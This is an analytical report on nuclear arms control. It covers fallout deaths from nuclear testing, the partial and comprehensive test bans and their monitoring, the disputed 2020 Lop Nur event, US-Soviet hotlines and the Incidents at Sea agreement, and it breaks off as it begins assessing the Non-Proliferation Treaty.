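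Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that since the 1980s university and civilian government scientists have mostly predicted severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have mostly questioned it. Ross thinks the laboratories have an interest in keeping nuclear strikes credible. The civilian scientists also had political aims, since many hoped their findings would discourage a first strike. Whether the cooling predictions are right depends on physical questions, such as how concrete burns, and not on either group's motives.

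Congress asked for an independent review, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee did no modelling of its own and did not take sides. It found that some of the largest uncertainties concern the fires, their emissions and how societies would respond. It also criticised earlier studies for assuming that governments would fire their whole arsenals, when about half is more likely. Its largest scenario uses 2,000 warheads, almost exactly half the number deployed today. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

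### Why harm does not fall in proportion

In Xia and colleagues' table, a war with 500 weapons uses 89 percent fewer than one with 4,400, but leaves only 53 percent fewer people without food. The comparison is rough because the two wars involve different countries. Still, there are general reasons to expect harm to fall by a smaller share than arsenals. Attackers who aim at cities would hit the largest ones first, so each additional warhead tends to hit a place with fewer people and less to burn. Smoke has diminishing effects. If one layer blocks half the sunlight, a second equal layer blocks only half of what remains. Many of the warheads that governments scrapped were also in storage or had short ranges, so they might never have reached a city.

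The number of lives the cuts would save in a full-scale war therefore depends on which soot estimate is right. Xia and colleagues estimate that 4,400 warheads would leave about 80 percent of the people in their study without food, so the much larger arsenals of the 1980s could not have been much deadlier. To halve that toll, the war would have to be limited to about 500 warheads, fewer than China now has. If the Los Alamos scientists are right, most deaths would come from blast, fire and fallout in the countries under attack. In that case the cuts achieved far more, because a first strike could now directly destroy much less of the world's urban land.

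## What the nuclear test bans achieved

Governments have conducted more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, over half of them American, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). These tests harmed people in peacetime, so researchers can measure some of the harm that the test bans prevented.

### How fallout reached people

When a bomb explodes near the ground, the fireball vaporises soil and mixes it with radioactive material. The heaviest particles land downwind within hours. High winds carry lighter ones across a continent over several days, and rain brings them down. The largest hydrogen bombs push debris into the stratosphere, where it can stay for a year or more and spread around the world.

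Three radioactive substances matter most. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, but it reaches people quickly through milk. Meyers (2021), in *Some Unintended Fallout from Defense Policy*, explains that cows ate contaminated grass, American households of the 1950s drank fresh local milk, and the iodine collected in the thyroid glands of the people who drank it. Most atmospheric tests in Nevada took place between March and August, when many cows were grazing. Strontium-90 has a half-life of about 29 years and behaves like calcium, so it settles in bones and teeth. Carbon-14 lasts for thousands of years and enters all living things.

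In 1955 the US government told people near the Nevada test site that fallout was not "a serious hazard to any living thing" outside the site. Documents that later became public showed that officials knew of the health risk and tried to suppress medical studies of it.

### Three inspections or seven

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It exploded with a force of 15 megatons, more than twice what its designers expected. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died that September. Protests spread, and India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing.

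In 1958 scientists from the Western and Soviet blocs met in Geneva and concluded that about 180 monitoring stations could detect underground explosions down to about 5 kilotons and tell most of them from earthquakes. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing that autumn. But new American data showed that small explosions were harder to identify than the scientists had thought. American physicists also worked out that a government could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavern.

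The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States soon followed. In 1962 governments carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year.

Both sides said they wanted to ban all tests. The United States wanted inspectors to look for radioactive debris at the sites of tremors that seismographs could not identify. After the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered up to three inspections a year. He apparently believed, from a conversation between diplomats, that the Americans would accept this. The United States had been asking for eight to ten and came down to seven in early 1963, but neither side moved further.

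How much this gap mattered depended on the number of unexplained tremors. Suppose, as an invented example, that each year the Soviet Union had 50 unexplained earthquakes and hid ten tests among them. Inspectors choosing at random would have a 43 percent chance of catching at least one test with three inspections, and a 74 percent chance with seven. Seven would be clearly better, but even three inspections a year would give them an 81 percent chance within three years.

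Agreeing on the number of inspections might not have been enough to secure a complete test ban. The two sides had not settled how large an area inspectors could search, and opposition from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff would have made Senate approval difficult. In July 1963 the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests. Each side could detect tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water from outside the other's territory, so a ban on those needed no inspectors. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on the text of the Partial Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks.

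### What changed in the air

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain ended their atmospheric testing. France and China did not sign the treaty, and they carried out nearly 70 atmospheric tests between 1964 and 1980, about four a year, compared with almost 120 tests in the atmosphere in 1962 alone. The French and Chinese tests totaled about 30 megatons, compared with more than 400 megatons for all atmospheric tests before the treaty. France moved its testing underground after 1974, by which time Australia and New Zealand had taken it to the International Court of Justice. China's last atmospheric test was in October 1980.

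Carbon-14 in northern hemisphere air peaked soon after the treaty at nearly twice its natural level. The excess then halved roughly every decade as the oceans and plants absorbed it. In a large survey of baby teeth from St Louis, children born around 1963 had roughly 50 times as much strontium-90 as those born in 1950, and the level fell in children born later.

The treaty probably made a considerable difference to atmospheric testing. Such testing might have declined anyway, because public opposition was growing and underground tests could serve most military purposes. But the previous halt, which no treaty required, ended with the largest series of explosions in history.

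The 1963 treaty did much less to slow weapons development. About 70% of all nuclear tests took place after it, nearly all of them underground. By Meyers's figures, tests at the Nevada site after 1963 released about 34 times as much explosive energy as the atmospheric tests there in the 1950s.

### How many people fallout killed

Meyers estimated deaths from the Nevada tests of 1951 to 1958 using yearly data from 2,949 US counties. The National Cancer Institute had already estimated how much iodine-131 landed in each county from radiation monitors and weather records. Far from the test site, a county's exposure depended largely on whether rain fell as the cloud passed, which was close to random. Meyers compared changes in death rates after a county's first heavy fallout with changes in counties that had not yet had any, adjusting for weather, income, education and other factors.

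After a county's first heavy fallout, deaths from all causes rose by 0.29 per 1,000 people a year, or about 3 percent, and cancer deaths by 0.04 per 1,000. Deaths from car accidents and from influenza and pneumonia, which Meyers did not expect fallout to affect, hardly changed. A related calculation that follows each county for ten years gives about 360,000 extra deaths, including 81,000 from cancer. When Meyers used each county's average fallout over time instead of its first heavy exposure, the total was 88,000 to 280,000.

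Researchers at the National Cancer Institute based their estimates on radiation doses instead of death records. They estimated how much radiation people received and multiplied it by the cancer risk per unit of dose, which is known largely from studies of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors. Meyers reports that they estimated the Nevada tests caused about 49,000 cases of thyroid cancer, which is rarely fatal, and up to 12,000 deaths from other cancers. Meyers's own estimates of cancer deaths are about two to seven times as high.

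The dose-based figure could be too low, because it leaves out other diseases that radiation may cause, but the reasons to doubt Meyers's larger numbers are stronger. The extra deaths peak four or five years after the fallout, while most cancers caused by radiation, apart from leukaemia, take ten years or more to appear. In the 360,000 estimate, more than three-quarters of the extra deaths are not from cancer. 95 percent of the counties eventually had heavy fallout, so the result depends mainly on comparing counties exposed earlier with counties exposed later. Anything else that affected those groups differently in the 1950s could distort it.

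In January 2026 the charity Norwegian People's Aid estimated that nuclear tests will have caused at least four million early deaths worldwide, about half from cancer and half from heart attacks and strokes. The estimate is much higher than the American figures because it covers the whole world, every country's tests and more diseases.

In 1993 the United Nations committee on radiation estimated that atmospheric tests would expose people to a combined dose of 7 million person-sieverts by 2200 (the sum of everyone's individual doses in sieverts). Over the next 10,000 years the total would reach 30 million, mostly from carbon-14. At the usual risk of about 5 percent per sievert, these doses would cause 350,000 cancer deaths by 2200 and 1.5 million in all.

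| Estimate | Population | Period | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Cancer Institute researchers | United States | Lifetimes of those exposed | Up to 12,000, from cancers other than thyroid |
| Meyers | United States | About ten years after fallout | 88,000 to 360,000, all causes |
| UN committee's doses at 5 percent per sievert | World | To 2200 | 350,000, cancer |
| UN committee's doses at 5 percent per sievert | World | About 10,000 years | 1.5 million, cancer |
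| Norwegian People's Aid | World | Past and future | At least 4 million, cancer and heart disease |

The global figures depend on the assumption that even a tiny dose of radiation carries a proportionally tiny risk. Most radiation agencies accept this assumption for planning, but nobody can confirm it directly at such low doses.

Meyers also estimates how many American lives the bans saved, assuming that deaths rise in proportion to explosive energy and that the United States would otherwise have carried out its underground tests above ground. The estimates are 54,900 to 175,300 lives for the 1958 to 1961 moratorium and 3 million to 9.7 million for the Partial Test Ban. The highest figure would mean that, without the ban, fallout would have caused about one in six American deaths for three decades, which is hard to believe. Meyers acknowledges that above-ground tests would probably have been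 smaller, and that public opinion might have stopped them anyway.

A more modest assumption is that atmospheric testing would have continued for ten more years at its average pace from 1951 to 1962. With the UN committee's dose estimates, that would mean a little under 300,000 additional cancer deaths worldwide by 2200. The figure is rough, but the treaty plausibly saved hundreds of thousands of lives.

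### The comprehensive ban

Scientists began preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans nuclear explosions of any size, long before governments were ready to negotiate. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up an international group of seismologists, which ran three worldwide trials of data exchange over the next two decades. When negotiations began in 1994, a working model of much of the monitoring system already existed.

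The Soviet Union had already stopped testing in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992. France and China finished their last tests in 1996, shortly before the treaty was ready. The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty that September by 158 votes to 3.

The CTBT cannot enter into force until it is ratified by 44 named states, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors when it was negotiated. This rule was meant to bring in every country that might build a bomb, but it gives each of the 44 a veto. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, partly because opponents doubted that monitors could detect small tests or that American warheads would stay reliable without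 testing. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (September 2026) put the number of ratifications at 179.

Although the treaty is not in force, testing has almost stopped. Governments carried out about 2,050 tests before September 1996, or 40 a year, and have openly carried out ten since then. India and Pakistan each announced two in 1998, and North Korea carried out six between 2006 and 2017. The treaty did not cause the whole decline, because three of the five main testing countries had stopped years earlier. But it probably gave France and China a deadline for finishing their tests, and it has made resuming tests politically harder.

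The CTBTO, which runs the monitoring system, had 307 of a planned 337 facilities operating in February 2026, according to its head, Floyd (2026). Seismic stations record waves in the ground. Underwater microphones detect explosions at sea, and other sensors pick up very low-frequency sound in the air. Another set of stations samples the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear.

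An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so it tends to produce strong compression waves, while an earthquake comes from rock sliding along a fault and produces more sideways shaking. Groups of seismometers can detect weaker signals than a single instrument can. In theory, 16 instruments together are four times as sensitive as one (Kitov 2026, *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*).

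According to *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026), the system can detect a nuclear explosion of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb, and it detected all six North Korean tests. The scientists who met in 1958 had hoped for a threshold of 5,000 tonnes. For explosions below 500 tonnes, the treaty provides for on-site inspections, but these can begin only once it is in force. In Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026), Floyd described an inspection rehearsal in Namibia with about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia.

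### Did China test in 2020?

In February 2026 the US government accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, its former test site, and of preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026) calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated the CTBT. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for new American tests.

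The public evidence is a tremor of magnitude 2.75, which a station in Kazakhstan recorded from about 720 kilometres away. Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said there was very little chance that it was anything other than a single explosion (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). He would not say whether the government had other intelligence.

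The CTBTO first said that its system had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day. After Yeaw gave the exact time, it reported two very small events 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and Floyd said the data could not establish their cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, found strong compression waves, which could point to an explosion. But it had only one good station, and earthquakes can produce the same pattern, so it could neither confirm nor rule out a test.

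If the tremor was a nuclear explosion in close contact with rock, its yield was perhaps tens of tons, according to Ben Dando of NORSAR. The US government says China muffled the explosion in an underground chamber, a technique called decoupling. In that case the yield could have been hundreds of tons, or even a kiloton.

How much a chamber muffles an explosion depends on the rock. Chambers in salt have reduced the apparent yield by a factor of up to 70, but a 2012 National Academies report cited by Liang puts the factor for hard rock at 20 to 40. China's earlier tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock. Kitov gives a factor of only 5 to 10 for long, tunnel-like chambers. Hiding a one-kiloton explosion would require a cavity about 20 metres in radius, and radioactive gas could still escape through cracks.

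Kitov also searched the CTBTO's data for 21 to 23 June 2020 for signals resembling those from known earlier events. Kitov found 30 possible events in the region, while the CTBTO's bulletin listed only one. Most were in places with known seismic or industrial activity, and their timing suggests mining. Kitov did not have the exact time of the alleged test, so the search could not establish whether it took place, but it shows how many small events routine monitoring misses.

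In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite photographs of one tunnel area taken in March 2020 and three days after the alleged test. They saw no significant change, though China could have tested elsewhere on the site.

A small test may have taken place, but the public evidence does not show that one was likely. Inspectors might have settled the question by promptly sampling for radioactive gases near the site, but neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty that would allow such inspections.

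Even with better sensors, countries could still argue over whether an experiment broke the ban. All nuclear powers may carry out subcritical experiments, which use plutonium but do not start a self-sustaining chain reaction, and these might look the same from outside as a tiny nuclear explosion. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, proposed that the United States, Russia and China observe each other's experiments with radiation detectors, according to the Arms Control Association. This would be easier to arrange than ratification by nine countries. As a fallback, Rodgers and Bermudez suggest allowing very small tests, with yields perhaps below 500 tons of TNT, under open monitoring. The limit would then match what the monitoring system can detect, but some useful weapons tests would become legal.

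### Threats to resume testing

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions. He gave the order to the Department of War, although the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads (Lewis and Stein, 2025, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*). Trump also accused Russia and China of testing secretly, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

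President Putin replied in November 2025 that Russia would keep to the CTBT but respond if others tested. The Russian Foreign Ministry repeated this position in September 2026, according to the state outlet RT's *Rusia ante preparativos de EE.UU. para ensayos nucleares* (2026). That month the Arms Control Association said the Trump administration had taken no active steps towards explosive testing in 2026 but was probably still considering it. On 30 September, NNSA (2026) announced an underground chemical explosion in Nevada, meant to improve the detection of decoupled nuclear tests. As of early December 2026, no country had openly tested a nuclear weapon since North Korea in 2017.

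### Testing and the risk of war

The test bans probably did more to reduce the harm from testing than the risk of war. They removed no warheads and gave leaders no more time to judge whether a warning of attack was real. The world's arsenals kept growing for 23 years after the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, and China has roughly tripled its arsenal since 2019 without an acknowledged test. The 1963 treaty may have improved US-Soviet relations after the Cuban missile crisis, but they were already improving, which helped produce the treaty.

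A complete ban can slow the development of new weapons. A country can build a simple fission bomb without testing it, as the United States did with the Hiroshima design, but hydrogen bombs and compact warheads are much harder to develop without tests. The 2012 National Academies report found that secret tests below 100 tons could help with safety and simple low-yield weapons, while tests between 100 tons and a kiloton could help improve more advanced designs. A government that kept its tests below the detection limit could therefore learn from them, but probably not enough to rely on an entirely new hydrogen bomb.

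China may have the most to gain from testing among the major powers. It has acknowledged 45 tests, compared with 1,054 by the United States, and more tests could help it develop smaller warheads and put more of them on each missile. Since missiles with several warheads can make a first strike more tempting, a moratorium that slows this development could modestly reduce the risk of war. The United States also has a reason not to resume testing, because its less experienced rivals would learn more from each new test than it would.

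A test ban can also make it harder to improve warhead safety. In the 1950s the United States ran tests to check that a warhead would not produce a nuclear explosion if one of its conventional charges went off by accident. In 1957 one of these tests unexpectedly released the equivalent of 500 tons of TNT. Countries with little test experience may now be less sure how their warheads would behave in an accident.

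## Hotlines and rules for encounters between forces

The test bans did little to help leaders in a crisis find out what the other side was doing. Other agreements addressed that problem without limiting any weapons. They set up hotlines between capitals, made rules for ships and aircraft that meet at sea, and required advance notice of missile launches.

### Slow messages in the Cuban missile crisis

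In October 1962 the White House and the Kremlin had no direct link. Diplomatic messages went over commercial channels to the two embassies, and coding, translating and delivering them often took hours, according to a 1963 press report that the blog Dead Presidents Daily (2007) reproduces. The Soviet ambassador later recalled that a Western Union messenger on a bicycle collected his coded telegrams to Moscow.

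On 26 October Khrushchev sent President Kennedy a letter of about 3,000 words offering a way to end the crisis. *In Case of Emergency* (2013) reports that the Americans needed more than 12 hours to receive and translate it, and that by then a second message had arrived. This one added a demand that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey, and Kennedy's advisers had to guess why the terms had changed. *Cuban Missile Crisis*, from JFK: The Last Speech, explains that the Soviet leaders feared an invasion of Cuba and broadcast the second message on the radio to avoid waiting for the telegraph. The broadcast saved time but made the offer public, so Kennedy could not accept it without seeming to trade away an ally's defences.

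While officials in Washington discussed the two letters on 27 October, a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American spy plane. Messages between the leaders lagged behind events, so either leader could have ordered an attack in response to a position the other had already given up. Three days later Khrushchev told a Czechoslovak ally that the Kremlin "had to act very quickly", according to minutes in the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022).

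Slow messages made it more likely that one side would misjudge the other, though they did not cause the crisis, and a faster link would not have settled what to do about the missiles. Both governments wanted to fix the delays afterward.

### The Moscow-Washington link

The economist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin suggested a direct line between Washington and Moscow in 1958 (Simon and Simon, 2017, *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*). Talks stalled until after the Cuban missile crisis. The two governments signed an agreement in June 1963, and the line opened that August.

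The hotline was a pair of teleprinter links, not a red telephone, according to Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline*. Operators at the Pentagon typed each message onto punched tape and sent it in code, and a machine in Moscow printed it for translation. Negotiators chose text because a telephone call could lead to emotional outbursts, mistranslation and hasty decisions. A 1971 agreement added satellite circuits, which were less vulnerable than cables, and later upgrades added images, email and chat.

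The hotline's operators exchanged only test messages and New Year greetings until 5 June 1967, the first day of the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. That morning a message from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, took 12 minutes to reach the Pentagon, according to The Liberty Incident, a website about an attack on an American ship during the war. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara then learned that the American terminal was in the Pentagon and had the line extended to the White House.

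The two sides exchanged 20 messages in six days. The best-documented success came on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship. President Johnson told Kosygin that American aircraft were flying to help the ship, so that Moscow would not mistake them for an intervention. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador to Moscow, who was advising Johnson in Washington at the time, recalled that this was exactly the right use of the line and that it made a big impression on the Russians.

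The hotline worked less well for negotiating. On the morning of 6 June Johnson asked Kosygin to support a ceasefire and a withdrawal of forces. Kosygin took more than eight hours to reply, and in the meantime the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations accepted a ceasefire without a withdrawal. The Americans would probably have agreed to include the withdrawal, as Moscow preferred, but they took the deal that was better for them. Moscow could not coordinate with its own diplomats as quickly as the hotline carried messages.

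On 10 June Kosygin used the line to threaten action, "including military", if Israel did not stop its advance in Syria. Johnson sent a calm reply 42 minutes later, although some advisers worried that politeness would look like backing down. He also moved American warships closer to Syria. The tension eased when Israel accepted a ceasefire, so it is hard to say how much the messages contributed.

Simon and Simon count 11 known episodes in which either side used the hotline during the Cold War. Scholars have ready access only to the messages from the first. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev used the line during the Middle East war of October 1973. But his most threatening message of that war, which suggested that Soviet troops might intervene alone, went through the Soviet embassy, and the United States responded by putting its forces on a higher alert. President Carter used the hotline to protest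 against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, but the protest did not stop it.

The United States wanted to reserve the hotline for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal diplomacy. Simon and Simon find that Moscow treated it as one diplomatic tool among many. They also note that neither side used it in the three weeks before the Six-Day War, when a direct exchange might have helped most.

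### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, and their aircraft flew low over each other's ships. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber flew low past an American aircraft carrier and crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew. The historian David Winkler attributes the incidents to the growth of the Soviet navy, the Vietnam War and the proximity of the two fleets, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

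The two navies agreed on rules in two rounds of talks, in October 1971 and May 1972. Ships had to stay well clear of each other and use agreed signals when manoeuvring close together. They were barred from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, shining searchlights at a ship's bridge, and obstructing a carrier that was launching aircraft. Pilots were not allowed to simulate attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them. The negotiators could not agree on a minimum distance, so captains still had to judge what "well clear" meant.

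The agreement also generally required three to five days' notice of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft. Complaints went through naval attachés, and officers from both navies met every year to review incidents. At the first meeting they worked out an addition that barred both sides from simulating attacks on each other's civilian ships. Because naval officers ran these meetings and kept them out of the news, they could discuss a captain's mistake without turning it into a diplomatic dispute.

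Pedrozo (2012) reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement taking effect. If incidents were independent and averaged a steady 100 a year, the count would usually vary by only about 10, so this drop is much too large to be chance. Winkler found that incidents also became less severe, according to a book review from Air University.

But other things changed around the same time as the agreement. US-Soviet relations were improving in 1972, and American forces left Vietnam the next year, which removed one of Winkler's causes. When relations worsened again, conduct at sea did too. In April 1980, four months after the invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of violating the agreement eight times in about two weeks, most or all of them around a single American ship watching a Soviet exercise. The head of the US Navy considered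 postponing that year's review, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022).

The best evidence that the rules mattered is that collisions continued where they did not apply. The agreement covered only the high seas, and in 1988 Soviet ships rammed two American warships in waters the Soviet Union claimed off Crimea. It also did not cover submerged submarines, and American and Russian submarines collided in 1992 and 1993, after the Cold War had ended. These are only a few cases, and the 1988 ramming was a deliberate response to a legal challenge. Still, the Soviet navy kept growing through the 1970s, which should have produced more incidents. The agreement probably caused much of the fall in incidents, though nobody has separated its effect from that of better relations.

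### Notices of accidents and launches

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other at once about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk war, and about any unidentified objects their warning systems detected. They also promised to give notice before launching missiles beyond their own territory towards the other country.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. These offices handle routine notices between the governments, including the thousands exchanged under New START, which keeps the hotline free for leaders. Under a 1988 agreement, each side gives at least 24 hours' notice before testing a long-range missile launched from land or a submarine. The notice includes the planned launch and impact areas.

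Notice of a launch helps only if it reaches the people watching the radar. Norway had told Russia in advance about the scientific rocket that caused the alarm of January 1995, but the message never reached the radar operators.

China has no such agreement with the United States. On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific. An American official said the countries China warned got at most two hours' notice, while China said it had given enough notice (*US Criticizes China Over Nuclear Missile Test in Pacific Ocean*, 2026). In August the United States and 40 other countries called for at least 24 hours' notice of such launches, citing a voluntary code of conduct that 145 states have joined (박, *한미일 등 40개국, 中 SLBM 시험발사 겨냥*, 2026).

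### Fail-safe reviews

A government can also reduce the chance of an accident through a fail-safe review, in which it examines its own weapons and command systems for ways that a mistake, a technical fault or an unauthorised person could cause a launch. NTI's *Three Strikes* points out that such reviews need no international agreement. The United States carried out one in the early 1990s and in the following years added coded locks to the launch systems on its missile submarines. Other countries have to take the results on trust, because publishing a list of weaknesses would help an attacker. But a safer command system protects everyone, even if rivals doubt that it is safer.

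### Unanswered calls and other objections

A hotline is useless if nobody answers. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in April 2001, Chinese officials did not return the US ambassador's calls for hours. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused to speak to his American counterpart. China may have stayed silent deliberately. The National Defense University argues that China harasses American surveillance ships and planes to make their missions riskier and more costly. A government with that aim has reason to avoid anything that makes encounters feel safe, including answering calls.

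A 1998 US-Chinese maritime agreement copied many provisions of the 1972 US-Soviet agreement, along with its yearly meetings, but did not work as well. This is because the Soviet navy sailed the world's oceans and wanted protection for its own ships, while most US-Chinese encounters happen near China, where American forces are the ones collecting intelligence.

Another objection is that safety rules could encourage risky behaviour. If the rules halved the chance of a collision in each close approach, but captains made twice as many approaches, there would be just as many collisions. The fall in incidents after 1972 suggests that this did not happen between the American and Soviet navies. A hotline can also carry threats, as Kosygin's message of 10 June did. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Securing the Signal* identifies newer dangers, including cyberattacks and deepfakes, which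 could leave a leader unsure whether a message is real.

Nobody has measured how much any of this changed the chance of nuclear war. Suppose, as an invented example, that crises create a 0.25 percent annual chance of nuclear war and a hotline cuts this by a tenth. The hotline would then prevent one nuclear war every 4,000 years on average. That would be a large benefit, given how many people a war could kill, but 63 years is too short a period to detect it. Miller (2021), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, calls hotlines "an insurance policy worth having", which seems fair despite this uncertainty.

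### Channels after 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, warning channels lasted better than negotiating channels. The United States broke off its talks with Russia on strategic stability. But the Kremlin said it used the risk reduction centres in November 2024 to warn Washington 30 minutes before firing a new missile at Ukraine. In August 2026 Russia's foreign ministry said it still exchanged launch notices with the United States, according to RT. That October a Russian deputy foreign minister said Russia had an emergency channel with NATO and used it when necessary, according to Kommersant. Senior American and Russian officers had less contact until February 2026, when the two countries agreed to restore high-level military dialogue after a break of more than four years (AP's *US and Russia agree to reestablish military dialogue after Ukraine talks* (2026)).

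India and Pakistan have a hotline between their directors of military operations. On 10 May 2025, after four days of fighting, the Pakistani director called his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to stop firing within about an hour and a half. American officials had also been calling both governments and claimed some of the credit. The hotline gave the two armies a quick way to stop once their governments wanted to, though it had not prevented the fighting. It had been less useful in March 2022, when India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately, and India took two days to admit the mistake publicly.

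### Why governments agreed so easily

These measures avoid most of the problems that held up arms limits. A hotline removes no weapons, so neither side has to worry about falling behind. It also needs no inspectors, so Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security hardly arises. If a ship breaks the 1972 rules by aiming its guns at another, the other crew can see it. Launch notices reveal a little more, but the other side's satellites and radars would usually detect the launch anyway.

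Both sides also benefit at once, as when the United States and the Soviet Union were both safer if Soviet leaders understood what American aircraft were doing near the *Liberty*. In the *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow* in June 1963, Kennedy called the hotline "a limited but practical step forward" and hoped that broader agreements would follow. The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed within weeks, though the shock of the Cuban crisis probably helped bring about both agreements and did more than the hotline to produce the treaty.

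The same features make it easy for governments to promise risk reduction without doing much. On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States said they would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The plan takes up one sentence of their declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the declaration set out no steps for managing those risks. A US-Chinese agreement on launch notices would be an obvious place to start, because Washington and Moscow have had one since 1988.

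## Whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty held down the number of nuclear states

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) aims to keep more governments from getting nuclear weapons, while hotlines and limits on arsenals apply to governments that already have them. Each new nuclear state adds a command system that could fail and more pairs of countries that could fight a nuclear war. Four nuclear states make six pairs, nine make 36, and 25 would make 300. Most of these pairs are not enemies, but the number of dangerous pairs would probably grow too.

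### The bargain of 1968

The treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970. It counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other country can join only as a non-nuclear state.

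Non-nuclear members promise not to make nuclear weapons or accept them from anyone. They also agree to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they don't divert material from their civilian nuclear plants to weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand over weapons or help others make them. In return, non-nuclear members keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and countries with the technology promise to share it. Under Article VI, all members promise to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

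The non-nuclear states' promises are much more precise than the promise to disarm in Article VI, which has no deadline or inspectors and does not require negotiations to succeed. The treaty sets no penalties for breaking any of its promises, and each of the five nuclear-weapon states can block an amendment.

A member may leave the treaty if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. It must give three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council, and give its reasons. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) show that the negotiators copied this clause from the 1963 test ban and added the requirements to notify the Security Council and give reasons. These additions give other governments a chance to respond but can't stop a country from leaving.

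The treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which members had to decide whether to extend it. In May 1995 they made it permanent. *A subtle call to greatness* describes how the American delegation outmanoeuvred a large majority of the world's states to win an unconditional extension. Non-nuclear states could then no longer threaten to let the treaty expire, which had been their strongest means of pressing for disarmament.

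The NPT has 191 members by the UN's count. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea is the only country to have left.

### Kennedy's forecast

In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing "15 or 20 or 25" of them (Kennedy, *The President's News Conference*, 1963). By 1975 there were seven at most, counting Israel, and there are nine today.

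The gap between the 25 nuclear states Kennedy warned of and today's nine does not measure what the NPT achieved. Kennedy was arguing for a test ban, and he said this would happen "unless we are successful". He did not list the countries or explain how he reached the number. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that dozens of countries could build a bomb. Many of them, though, may never have wanted one.

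### Comparing members with non-members

*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* by Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) is the most careful statistical study of the treaty's effect. It covers 1970 to 2000, and each observation is a country-year, such as Brazil in 1980. Governments that want the bomb have a reason not to join, so simply comparing members with non-members would not isolate the treaty's effect. Fuhrmann and Lupu therefore used other facts about each country to estimate how likely it was to have ratified the treaty by a given year. They matched member country-years with non-member country-years that were similar on these measures, then ran a regression on the matched sample.

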